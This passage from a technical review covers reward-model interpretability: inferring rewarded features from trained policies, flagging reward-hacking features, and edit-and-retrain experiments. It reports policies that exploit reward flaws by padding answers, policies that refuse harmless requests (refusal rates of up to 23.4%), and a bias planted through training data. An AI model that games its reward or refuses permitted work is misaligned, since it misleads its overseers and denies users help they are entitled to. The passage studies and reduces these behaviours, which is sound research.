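| Marks and colleagues, auditing game | Known by design for 47 biases, neutral for five | Yes, for the rewarded and the unrewarded biases | Teams used features to find the documents, not to measure the reward's effect |

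## Inferring the rewarded features from a trained policy

Many developers keep their reward models private, so a researcher may have only the trained policy and the model it started from. To infer the rewarded features, the researcher can sample answers from both models, fit a new reward model that explains how the answers differ, and decompose that reward model with an SAE. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) developed such a procedure in *IR³* and used it to retrain policies that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward.

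### Fitting a reward to two policies

The method inverts the exact reweighting formula to infer rewards from changes in probability. For answers to the same prompt, $r/\beta$ equals $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant, so an answer that became four times as likely must have scored $\beta \ln 4$ points more than one whose probability stayed the same.

Beigi and colleagues estimate $r/\beta$ by training a new network, $\hat r$, to recognise the trained policy's answers. For each prompt they take one answer $y^+$ from the trained policy and $K = 4$ answers $y_j^-$ from the reference policy, and minimise a contrastive loss:

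$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)}}{e^{\hat r(x,y^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\hat r(x,y_j^-)}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability the network gives to the right answer. If the network scores the trained policy's answer 2 and the other four 0, the fraction is $7.39/11.39$, or about 65%. With $K = 1$ this is the Bradley-Terry loss, with the trained policy's answers in place of the chosen ones. The constant and the reference probabilities cancel, so the method needs only sampled answers.

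A researcher with both models' weights could directly compute the log-ratio, which is the implicit reward of direct preference optimisation. The separate network is still useful because it has a final hidden state and a reward direction, which an SAE can decompose.

Unlike counting, fitting a reward can also separate properties that occur together. In the earlier example, long answers rose from 30% to 49% because they tended to contain worked examples, even though the reward model penalised length. Among answers with a worked example, short ones became about 4.5 times as common and long ones only 2.5 times. The fitted reward would therefore be about 0.6 points lower for the long ones, which is the true penalty of 0.3 divided by $\beta = 0.5$.

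Other tools compare models without fitting a reward, so they don't show what the reward favoured. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an SAE to find properties that are more common in one collection of text than another, at one-half to one-eighth the cost of using a frontier language model. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on word embeddings combined with language models' probabilities to find the kinds of text on which one model does better than another.

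### Scoring features and flagging exploits

Beigi and colleagues train the SAE with an extra term that penalises errors in the score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(\hat w \cdot h - \hat w \cdot \hat h\big)^2,$$

where $\hat w$ is the reward direction of the fitted network. An error at right angles to $\hat w$ costs the same as in an ordinary SAE, while an error along it costs more. For one answer, the products $\omega_i z_i$ of each feature's reward weight and activation form what the paper calls a scorecard.

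The next step requires about 100 to 500 known exploits, meaning answers that score highly because of a flaw in the reward. For each feature, the researchers average the contribution $\omega_i z_i$ over these exploits to get $\bar H_i$, and compare it with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ over the texts used to train the SAE:

$$H_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $H_i$ exceeds 2. A permutation test checks that random sets of answers rarely give such a high value.

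This index can miss common features. Suppose a feature is either off or active at a fixed strength, and is active in a share $p$ of ordinary texts. Even if it is active in every exploit, its index can't exceed $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is below 2 whenever $p$ is above 20%. Real activations vary in strength, so this limit is approximate, but rare features can still score higher than common ones. If the ordinary texts include many of the trained policy's own answers, an exploit that the policy uses often will be harder to flag than one it uses occasionally.

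The index can also flag a feature that only tracks the topic of the prompt. If most of the known exploits answer medical questions, a feature for medicine may pass the threshold even though it adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given question. The contrastive loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, leaves that amount undetermined. Comparing exploits with ordinary answers to the same prompts would avoid this problem.

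### Four ways of retraining

The flagged features split the fitted reward into two parts, $\hat r = \hat r_{\mathrm{clean}} + \hat r_{\mathrm{exploit}}$. Beigi and colleagues then continue training the exploiting policy in one of four ways:

1. **Remove.** Reinforcement learning maximises $\hat r_{\mathrm{clean}}$ alone.
2. **Penalise.** It maximises $\hat r_{\mathrm{clean}} - \eta\,\hat r_{\mathrm{exploit}}$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty.
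3. **Cap.** It maximises $\hat r_{\mathrm{clean}}$ while keeping the average of $\hat r_{\mathrm{exploit}}$ below a limit, typically 10–20% of its original value. The program raises the penalty when the average is over the limit and lowers it when the average is under.
4. **Filter.** The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. The program picks the one with the highest $\hat r_{\mathrm{clean}} - \hat r_{\mathrm{exploit}}$, discards it if $\hat r_{\mathrm{exploit}}$ is still too high, and fine-tunes the policy on the rest without reinforcement learning.

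When the training program merely removes the features, the KL penalty works against it, because it keeps the new policy close to the exploiting one. If the fitted reward is exact, the ideal result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}} \;\propto\; \pi\, e^{\hat r_{\mathrm{clean}}/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\; e^{(1 + 1/\beta)\,\hat r_{\mathrm{clean}} \,+\, \hat r_{\mathrm{exploit}}}.$$

The retraining leaves the exploit term unchanged. Suppose the original reward had made padded answers four times as likely relative to equally good unpadded ones. That factor of four would remain after the retraining, and padding would become rarer only if padded answers scored worse on the clean features.

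Penalising the features changes the coefficient of $\hat r_{\mathrm{exploit}}$ to $1 - \eta/\beta$. With $\eta = \beta$, padding returns to the level that the clean reward alone would have produced, and a larger $\eta$ pushes it below that level. A researcher could also train the reference policy again on $\hat r_{\mathrm{clean}}$, which would leave no exploit term to cancel.

### How well the reconstruction worked

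Beigi and colleagues tested the reconstruction on policies whose true reward they knew. They trained Llama-2-7B on each of five existing reward models, fitted a new reward to each trained policy's answers, and compared the two rewards' scores. They also trained a fresh copy of the starting model on each fitted reward and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original trained policy. A win rate of 50% would mean GPT-4 found the two equally good.

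| True reward model | Rank correlation with fitted reward | Pairs ranked the same way | Win rate of policy trained on fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The highest correlation among the five reward models was 0.89. The abstract reports this figure, but the introduction incorrectly gives it as the minimum for every reward model. Reaching 0.89 required 50,000 contrastive pairs. With 5,000 pairs the correlation was 0.79, and using 100,000 brought no further gain. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

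Between 89% and 93% of the answers in the top tenth by one reward were also in the top tenth by the other, compared with about 70% expected if the scores followed a joint normal distribution with these correlations. One possible explanation is that the trained policy's answers form a separate high-scoring cluster. Part of the correlation would then come from the network telling the two policies apart, which it was trained to do. A correlation among answers by one policy to the same prompt would be a harder test.

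One experiment compared training on the fitted reward with other ways of copying the trained policy. The starting model had an average true reward of 2.15 and the original trained policy 4.55. The policy trained on the fitted reward reached 4.41, or 94% of the gain. But its KL divergence from the original policy was 0.024, about half the starting model's 0.0458, so it seems to reach nearly the same reward with a noticeably different distribution of answers. These divergences may be unreliable, because the value for one setting is given as 0.021 in one of the paper's tables and 0.21 in another. Direct preference optimisation on the same answers came closer to the original policy, with a divergence of 0.018 and a reward of 4.52, but it produces no separate reward network to decompose.

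### Detecting and reducing the exploits

The researchers studied three kinds of exploitation. In a synthetic setting, they trained a policy on a flawed proxy reward and judged it by a second reward they treated as true. Of the other two policies, one padded its answers and the other refused harmless requests. The index flagged 22 features for padding, including eight for wordy elaboration and six for restatement. It also flagged 19 for excessive caution, such as stock refusals and hedging.

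GPT-4o named these features using only passages from the known exploits, so a feature that is active on every list would look like a feature for padding with lists. The Pythia experiments had the same problem.

The table shows how well the total contribution of the flagged features separated exploits from ordinary answers. The values are AUROC, the chance that a random exploit ranks above a random ordinary answer.

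| Exploitation | Proxy reward | Simple heuristic | Flagged features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Padding | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The flagged features had an advantage over thresholds on length or reward because the researchers selected them using labelled exploits. A classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline. The abstract also gives precision as above 90%, but none of the tables include precision at any threshold.

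Retraining reduced all three kinds of exploitation. The next table compares it with the original training and three existing remedies, including InfoRM, which uses information theory to limit what the reward model can respond to. The first two columns of numbers cover the synthetic setting, the next two cover padding, and the last two cover caution.

| Training | True reward | Proxy minus true reward | Longer and worse | Win rate at equal length | Refuses harmless requests | Refuses harmful requests |
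|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.52 | 1.86 | 0.42 | 50.0% | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| KL regularisation | 3.78 | 1.42 | 0.35 | 54.8% | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 0.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 | – | – | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Features removed | 4.21 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 63.5% | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Features penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 67.2% | 8.2% | 91.2% |
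| Features capped | 4.35 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 68.5% | 8.8% | 90.9% |
| Answers filtered | 4.12 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 71.8% | 11.5% | 90.2% |

In the synthetic setting, penalising the features lowered the policy's proxy reward from 5.38 to 4.79 and raised its true reward, as expected if the policy had stopped exploiting the proxy. Penalising and capping beat simple removal on every measure, which agrees with the calculation above. Filtering did worst of the four methods on most measures, but it had the highest win rate at equal length and took 5–10 GPU-hours instead of 20–50.

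Beigi and colleagues did not retrain with random features removed, so the gains could partly come from further training on the fitted reward. The evidence on capability is also incomplete. The abstract reports that capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's, but the paper gives benchmark results only for policies trained on the unedited fitted reward. Those policies came within 0.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on GSM8K.

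The retraining results concern the policies' text, not their internal features. The researchers had the five true reward models that shaped the policies but did not train SAEs on them, so they never tested whether those models contain the features they found.

### Many rewards explain the same policy

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions can fit the same behaviour even with unlimited data. It calls this ambiguity harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a similar test.

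The unknown prompt-dependent constant is harmless when one trains a new policy on the whole fitted reward. When one names or deletes individual features, however, ambiguity about how much each contributes to the reward can matter a great deal. Suppose restatements and caveats always occur together in the sampled answers, and each pair adds one point. A network that credits restatements with the whole point gives these answers the same scores as one that credits restatements and caveats with half a point each. Deleting the restatement feature would remove the whole point in the first network but only half of it in the second.

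Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) saw this ambiguity in practice in *Insights from the Inverse*, where they trained small Pythia models to write less toxic text and then fitted rewards to the results. Eight versions of the reward from one fitting run classified toxicity about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. Part of this difference may be a shift in the reward's zero point, which does not affect training.

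They also tried the method on policies whose original training had gone badly. For the smaller model, the fitted reward was only 50% accurate, which is chance level. A policy trained on it wrote toxic text in 16.5% of cases, up from 12.4% before any reinforcement learning. The procedure can recover only what the policy learned, which may differ from what it was rewarded for.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, estimate a distribution of plausible rewards instead of a single one. Each reward is a weighted sum of fixed text features, and they update the distribution over the weights in five rounds, each with new pairs of answers. A policy trained on the average reward from the first round wrote repetitive, off-topic text that avoided toxic words. Policies trained on rewards from the second round on reduced toxicity about as well as one trained on the true reward.

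The distribution also narrowed with each round, which Bou and colleagues take as evidence that the ambiguity had shrunk. This is weak evidence for individual features, because the approximation treats the weights as independent. If two features nearly always occur together, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to divide it between them. An approximation with independent weights can't represent this, so it makes each weight look more certain than it is.

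The fitted reward also includes the effects of everything else that changed the policy. In *SimHack*, exploits became more common relative to correct programs, even though both earned the same reward. If the ratio of exploits to correct programs rose from 1:20 to 1:1, the fitted reward would be $\ln 20$, or about 3 points, higher for exploits than for correct programs. It would also assign reward to the five biases that the policy in the auditing game exploited without being rewarded for them. If a rewarded property is so rare that neither policy produces it, the samples contain no information about its reward.

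### Comparing forward and reverse lists

When the reward model is available, a researcher can run both the forward and reverse analyses. The forward analysis lists features that change the real reward model's score, and the reverse analysis lists features that change the fitted reward model's score. Because the forward analysis doesn't need a trained policy and the reverse analysis doesn't need the real reward model, a mistake in one is unlikely to recur in the other by chance.

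| Result for a feature | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| On both lists with the same sign | The reward model favours or penalises it, and the policy changed accordingly |
| On both lists with opposite signs | Correlated features that the fit failed to separate, or a side effect of training |
| Forward list only | Too rare to learn, no variation between answers to the same prompt, training too short, or a failed match |
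| Reverse list only | Another training stage, transfer between prompts, or an error in the fit |

The researcher first has to match features across the two networks, for example by their activations, and then compute each feature's contribution to the score difference, $\omega_i\,(z_i^A - z_i^B)$, for the same pairs of answers under both rewards. Using differences removes the prompt-dependent constant.

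The fitted reward estimates $r/\beta$, so each feature's contribution to it should be larger than its contribution to the real reward by the same factor, $1/\beta$. If most contributions are about twice as large but the one for code blocks is ten times as large, something other than the reward probably helped make code blocks more common in the policy's outputs. When $\beta$ is unknown, the typical ratio gives an estimate of $1/\beta$.

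Some overlap will occur by chance. Two lists of 50 drawn at random from 10,000 matched features would share 0.25 features on average. Features that are often active are more likely to make both lists, so the random lists should contain features that are active about as often as those in the real lists. Repeating the reverse analysis from different random starts shows the most agreement one can expect. Agreement is less informative if both networks inherited the feature from the same base model. The reference policy should be the model from immediately before reward training, or the reverse list will also reflect earlier fine-tuning.

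SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from features, would be a good test case because its feature weights are known. One could train a policy on its scores, try to infer the weights from the policy's answers alone, and count how many of the largest weights this analysis recovers with the right sign.

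## Removing a feature from the reward and training again

A close match between a reward model and a finished policy does not prove that the reward changed the policy, because pretraining, fine-tuning on sample answers or a correlated property could have produced the same match. A more direct test is to remove the feature from the reward, train a new policy on the edited reward, and see whether the property still spreads. Nadaf calls this the edit-and-retrain experiment and lists it as future work.

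Nadaf suggests starting with Skywork's agreement direction because it strongly affects the score. It may be a poor first target, though, since Skywork scored flattering agreement below an honest correction.

### The procedure

Suppose that reward training has raised the share of answers with an apology from 5% to 40%, and that a feature for apologies raises the reward model's score. To find out how much of the rise comes from that feature, a researcher could take these steps:

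1. Write down the share of apologies that the reweighting forecast predicts for each version of the reward, and decide in advance which checkpoints to compare.
2. Edit the reward so that the feature no longer affects the score.
3. Score several of the reference policy's answers to each prompt with both rewards, and check that the edit had the intended effect among answers to the same prompt.
4. Train policies on the original and edited rewards, starting from the same reference policy and using the same prompts and settings.
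5. Compare the trained policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy.
6. Count apologies with a detector that doesn't use the edited SAE.

The shared starting point matters because a policy that already apologises too much may keep doing so after the reward for apologising is removed. *IR³* retrained policies that had already learned to exploit their reward, so it tested whether an edited reward can undo a behaviour, not whether the original reward caused it.

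Comparing policies at equal KL divergence matters because an edit can weaken the whole training signal. Multiplying all scores by 0.8 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ by 25%, so a policy trained on an edited reward with less spread in its scores may apologise less only because it has changed less overall. Researchers can save checkpoints throughout training and plot the share of apologies against KL divergence for each reward. This comparison isn't perfectly neutral, because if apologies made up much of the original policy's divergence, a policy trained without the reward for apologising has to change more in other ways to reach the same divergence. The whole curve is therefore worth reporting, along with the result after equal numbers of training steps.

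The independent detector is meant to catch apologies that the SAE misses. A policy might learn to write "that one's on me", which a reader would count as an apology even if it doesn't activate the feature. A language model can count the apologies if it isn't told which reward trained each policy and if people have checked a sample of its labels.

### Ways to edit the reward

With an SAE on the final hidden state, and no rescaling after it, the simplest edit subtracts the feature's contribution from the score:

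$$r' = r - z_i\,(w_r \cdot d_i).$$

Removing a feature's contribution from the reward model leaves the score unchanged wherever the feature is inactive. In SARM, the reward model that Zhang and colleagues built from features, a researcher can do this by setting the feature's weight to zero. For an SAE in a middle layer, the researcher has to subtract $z_i d_i$, the feature's activation times its decoder direction, from the hidden state each time the reward model scores an answer.

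Projection changes the reward direction instead. If $d_i$ has length 1, the new direction is

$$w' = w_r - (w_r \cdot d_i)\,d_i.$$

No movement along $d_i$ affects the score any longer, even when the SAE counts the feature as inactive. The edit also changes the reward weight of every feature whose direction overlaps with $d_i$:

$$w' \cdot d_j = w_r \cdot d_j - (w_r \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot d_j).$$

For example, if the apology feature has a reward weight of 0.5 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the direction of a feature for thanks, projection lowers the weight for thanks by 0.15. A later change in how often the policy thanks users might then be a direct result of the edit.

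Editing a single feature may change the reward too little for the effect to show after retraining. In an SAE that Song and colleagues trained on one layer of a process reward model, an average of about 3,600 features were still active at the end of training. If several features jointly detect apologies, the researcher should remove them all at once. The SAE's training text also matters, since Shi and colleagues improved safety less in SAFER when they used an SAE that they had not fine-tuned on safety-related text.

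### Five versions of the reward

Comparing the original reward with one edited version leaves several explanations open. Three more versions help to separate them.

| Version of the reward | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original | Shows how far the property spreads without any edit |
| Target feature removed | Shows how far it spreads without that feature's contribution |
| Random feature removed, with an equal change in score variance | Tests whether any edit of this size would have had the same effect |
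| Target feature strengthened | Tests whether a larger reward for the feature makes the property more common |
| SAE inserted, no edit | Measures the effect of reconstruction error |

The random edit has to affect the scores as much as the target edit does, and removing a single random feature is rarely enough. Suppose that removing the apology feature lowers the average variance of the scores within a prompt from 4.0 to 3.4, while removing a typical random feature lowers it by 0.02. The control then has to remove about 30 random features unrelated to apologies, assuming their contributions are roughly independent. Each training run should use a different random set, because one set might happen to contain a feature that matters.

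Strengthening the feature, for instance by doubling its reward weight, provides a second test. If the feature causes the spread of apologies, they should be rarest when it is removed and most common when it is strengthened. The test is uninformative if nearly every answer already contains an apology under the original reward.

The version of the reward with an unedited SAE is necessary when the reward model scores the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real hidden state. In *SteerRM*, substituting the reconstruction without removing any feature moved Skywork's scores by around a point in some layers. If the edit only subtracts $z_i d_i$ from the original hidden state, this version is identical to the original reward and the researcher can leave it out.

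Editing the reward can also correct a mistaken reading of an earlier comparison. In the case of worked examples and long answers, long answers became more common even though the reward model penalised them. Removing the length feature from that reward would raise their predicted share further, from 49% to 64%, which would reveal the penalty.

### How many training runs

Two policies trained on the same reward can differ because of the order of the prompts and the answers sampled during training. The training run is therefore the unit of replication. Ten thousand answers from one policy describe that policy precisely, but they are still a sample of only one training run.

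Suppose five runs on the original reward produce apologies in 40% of answers on average, and five runs with the feature removed produce them in 30%. If the shares vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{4^2}{5} + \frac{4^2}{5}} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}.$$

With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.3 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the 10-point effect runs from about 4 to 16 points. This is enough to conclude that removing the feature made apologies rarer, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

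If the researcher sampled 2,000 answers from each of the five policies per reward and treated all 10,000 as independent, they would calculate a standard error of about 0.7 points, when the correct value is 2.5. Even sampling unlimited answers from every policy would lower the correct standard error only to 2.4 points, because nearly all the variation is between training runs.

Detecting smaller effects takes more runs. Five runs per reward would give a more than 90% chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points, but only about a 40% chance of detecting one of 5 points. Raising that second chance to 80% takes about 11 runs per reward. Training on all five versions of the reward, with five runs each, already takes 25 runs, so the checks on the reward model should come first because they need less compute.

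### Removing the feature inside the policy

Removing a feature from the reward and training again tests whether that feature caused the behaviour to spread, but not which of the policy's internal features now produce it. To test that, the researcher finds the policy feature that matches the one in the reward model and ablates it while the policy generates text.

Suppose ablating the feature cuts the share of answers with an apology from 40% to 10%, while ablating matched random features leaves it at 39%. If the answers are otherwise still normal, most of the apologising depends on the feature. But the same ablation would also reduce apologies in a policy that had learned to apologise from sample answers, so this result alone doesn't show whether the policy learned to apologise from the reward.

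If the ablation has no effect, the reward may still have caused the apologies, because other features or later layers can produce them. Repeating the ablation in the reference policy shows whether the apologies depended on the same feature before training, and repeating it in the policies trained on the edited reward shows whether they depend on that feature without the original reward.

### What each result would mean

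| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Apologies fall with the target removed, rise with it strengthened, and don't respond to the random edit | The feature's contribution to the reward is one cause of their spread |
| Apologies fall equally with the target edit and the random edit | The edits changed training in general |
| Inserting the SAE changes the share of apologies | Reconstruction error affects training, so the other SAE edits need this version as their baseline |
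| Removal has no effect, but strengthening raises the share | Training can amplify apologies, but something else sustains them under the original reward |
| Apologies fall and another unwanted property grows | The edit worked on its target and had a side effect |
| Ablation inside the policy stops apologies, but editing the reward does not | The internal feature carries the behaviour, but its counterpart in the reward model was not needed to train it |
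| No version differs from the original, and the intervals are narrow | Any effect of the feature is small for this policy and these settings |
| No version differs from the original, but the intervals are wide | The experiment can't tell |

A null result is convincing only if the edit clearly changed the scores of the policy's own answers and the experiment could have detected an effect large enough to matter. Suppose removing the feature lowers apologies by 1 point, with the same standard error of 2.5. The confidence interval runs from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of about 7, so a substantial effect is still possible. With nine runs per reward, the interval would extend only 4 points on either side of the estimate.

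Even a null result with a narrow confidence interval has several possible causes. The property may not vary among answers to the same prompt, for example, or it may be too rare for training to reinforce. The reward may also contain a second feature that is enough on its own to make apologies more common.

### Removing bias directions from reward models

Several studies have edited reward models in ways that would suit this experiment. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, removed linear directions from five reward models without using an SAE. To find a direction for uncertainty, they took the difference between the average final hidden states for answers such as "The answer is 12" and for versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They then projected this direction out. They built a direction for length from concise and wordy solutions to the same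 mathematics problems.

Before the edit, adding the uncertain wording to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The edit reduced this drop in every model. In an older model based on DeBERTa, removing the length direction cut the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on that benchmark stayed within one percentage point of its original 70.1%.

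The right removal strength depends on the model. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models prefer the label "confidence: high" when they rank the correct answer first. Removing the directions for confidence raised the correlation between label and correctness from 0.182 to 0.386 in a Skywork model based on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.350 to 0.129 in one based on Llama. In the Llama model, the directions evidently carried useful information as well as bias. Subtracting 1.5 times as much brought the correlation close to zero in both models.

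The method did not cleanly remove agreement with the user. The researchers chose questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The edit-and-retrain test therefore cannot isolate the effect of a property like this.

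Fein and colleagues did not train any policies on the edited rewards. In their closest test, a language model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. Removing the length direction lowered the average strength of the correlation between length and score among answers to the same prompt from 0.10 to 0.04. It also improved the length-adjusted quality of the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. Selection can favour only answers that the policy already writes, so these results don't show what training would do.

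Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, made a similar edit to eight reward models. They collected pairs in which a model preferred a flawed answer, such as one citing a fake authority, and derived a direction for each type of flaw. They then changed the reward direction to

$$w' = w_r - \alpha P w_r,$$

where $P$ projects onto the space that these directions span. With $\alpha = 1$ the edit removes the component in that space, and in general it leaves $1 - \alpha$ times the original. The researchers chose $\alpha$ separately for each model and ended up with values from 1.10 to 2.50, so in all eight models they reversed the component instead of merely removing it. The edited models chose the sound answer much more often, by over 20 percentage points on average for the targeted flaws. But a policy trained on one of these rewards would face a penalty for moving in those directions. If the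 flaws then became rarer, this would not prove that the original reward had encouraged them.

### Why the edited reward has to train a policy

An edit to the reward model can look successful on a benchmark and still make the trained policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can rule this out in general, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer.

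The proof describes each answer by three numbers, which one can think of as length, confidence and correctness. The reward model's score is the sum of all three, while true quality is correctness alone. An edit removes length from the score. The three numbers are uncorrelated in the test answers, but length may correlate with the other two in the reference policy's answers.

For a reference policy whose answers follow a normal distribution, the reweighting formula moves the average of each property by its covariance with the reward, divided by $\beta$. Write $\rho_{LC}$ for the correlation of length with confidence and $\rho_{LR}$ for its correlation with correctness, and let each property have variance 1. Removing length from the reward then changes the trained policy's averages by

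$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{LC}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{correctness}} = -\frac{\rho_{LR}}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, four reference policies give four different outcomes:

| Length and confidence | Length and correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Improvement with a side effect |
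| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The rows of the table differ only in the reference policy. The reward model, the edit and the test answers are the same in each, so the benchmark scores are too. The name "bias substitution" can be misleading, because the definition covers any change in another unwanted property combined with no gain in quality, including a decrease such as the fall in confidence in the table.

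Lamparth and colleagues also prove that researchers can tell the outcomes apart just by measuring quality, along with the other unwanted properties, in the policies trained before and after the edit. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The result covers only the properties the researcher lists, so a policy could still have picked up a bias that nobody measured.

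The impossibility proof does not apply when the test answers come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, because the researcher can then reweight the answers to estimate the effect of training in advance. The first step of the procedure uses this forecast, which fails when the trained policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

Measuring length bias across all prompts can hide bias among answers to the same prompt. When Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, the average strength of the correlation between length and score across all AlpacaEval answers fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. Training compares answers to the same prompt,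 so those three could affect a policy's answer length more after the correction than before.

Because the outcome depends on the reference policy, Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing an edit on at least two policies from different model families. Another reason to do so is that reward models score answers slightly higher or lower depending on how typical the wording is of particular language models, as Fein and colleagues found.

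The researchers reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that none reported enough to show that it had succeeded. Twelve showed that the quality of a policy's answers had improved but did not measure enough other properties. The researchers suggest treating a change in another property as zero if it is within its margin of error. In a small study that margin is wide, so the rule can treat a large change as zero.

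### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues also trained policies from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward was a Skywork reward model's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They trained four policies at each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
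| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The penalty therefore caused the decline, and an unusual run is an unlikely explanation because there were four runs per setting.

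The researchers conclude that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a strong length penalty directly discourages phrases expressing doubt because they take up tokens. Shorter answers may also leave a small model less room to recall a fact. Adding a penalty of similar size on an irrelevant property would show how much of the damage comes from adding any strong penalty.

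The experiment also differs from removing a feature because it added a length penalty while leaving the reward model's own response to length in place. Fein and colleagues had found that newer reward models, including this one, already tended to penalise wordy solutions to mathematics problems. The results show that editing one property of a reward can change other properties of the policy, but they do not show what would happen if the reward model ignored length.

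### A bias followed from the data to the policy

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) followed a single planted bias through every stage of training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", it wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked four of the fine-tuned model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers used the best and worst as a preference pair.

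In 41.21% of pairs, only the chosen answer contained "AI", and in 0.12%, only the rejected answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. The imbalance in the pairs came from the quality of the answers, and people who ranked a sample showed the same pattern.

A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word "AI". On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time, and the average scores were 5.84 with the word and 5.23 without it. In an experiment with two random seeds, PPO training on this reward raised the share of the policy's answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%.

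The reward model's bias was only one cause. The researchers also had four independent reward models, including SARM, choose the best of several answers by the planted policy. All four preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar, but "AI" still became more common among the chosen answers because the policy's better answers contained it. A reward can therefore spread a property that it slightly penalises, as the covariance rule predicts.

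To isolate the reward model's effect, Hahm and colleagues repeated the PPO training on two ordinary models in which the word "AI" had no link to quality. They trained new reward models on the biased pairs and compared each starting model with the checkpoint whose answers GPT-4.1 judged best. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B, but only from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. A biased reward can therefore bias a policy in which the link was not planted, but the effect was far smaller than in the planted policy. With 500 test prompts, the rise for Llama is only about twice its standard error, before counting variation between runs.

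Reward models designed to resist such biases limited the planted policy's use of "AI" only when they also limited the improvement in its answers. With two of them, use of the word peaked at 59% and 67%, but the policy's answers beat the starting policy's in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With a third, the word reached 100% of answers, and the policy won over 90% of comparisons. When a property is so closely linked to quality, it is hard to stop rewarding the property without also weakening the reward for quality.

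The study did not use SAEs, but its models would be good for trying out the edit-and-retrain test, because the bias is known and a text search is enough to measure it. A researcher could find the features for "AI" in the biased reward model, remove them, and train both kinds of policy again. Use of the word should stop growing in the ordinary models but keep growing in the planted policy, where the reward for good answers would also reinforce the word. If its use kept growing in the ordinary models, the SAE edit would have missed part of the bias.

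### The closest test with sparse features

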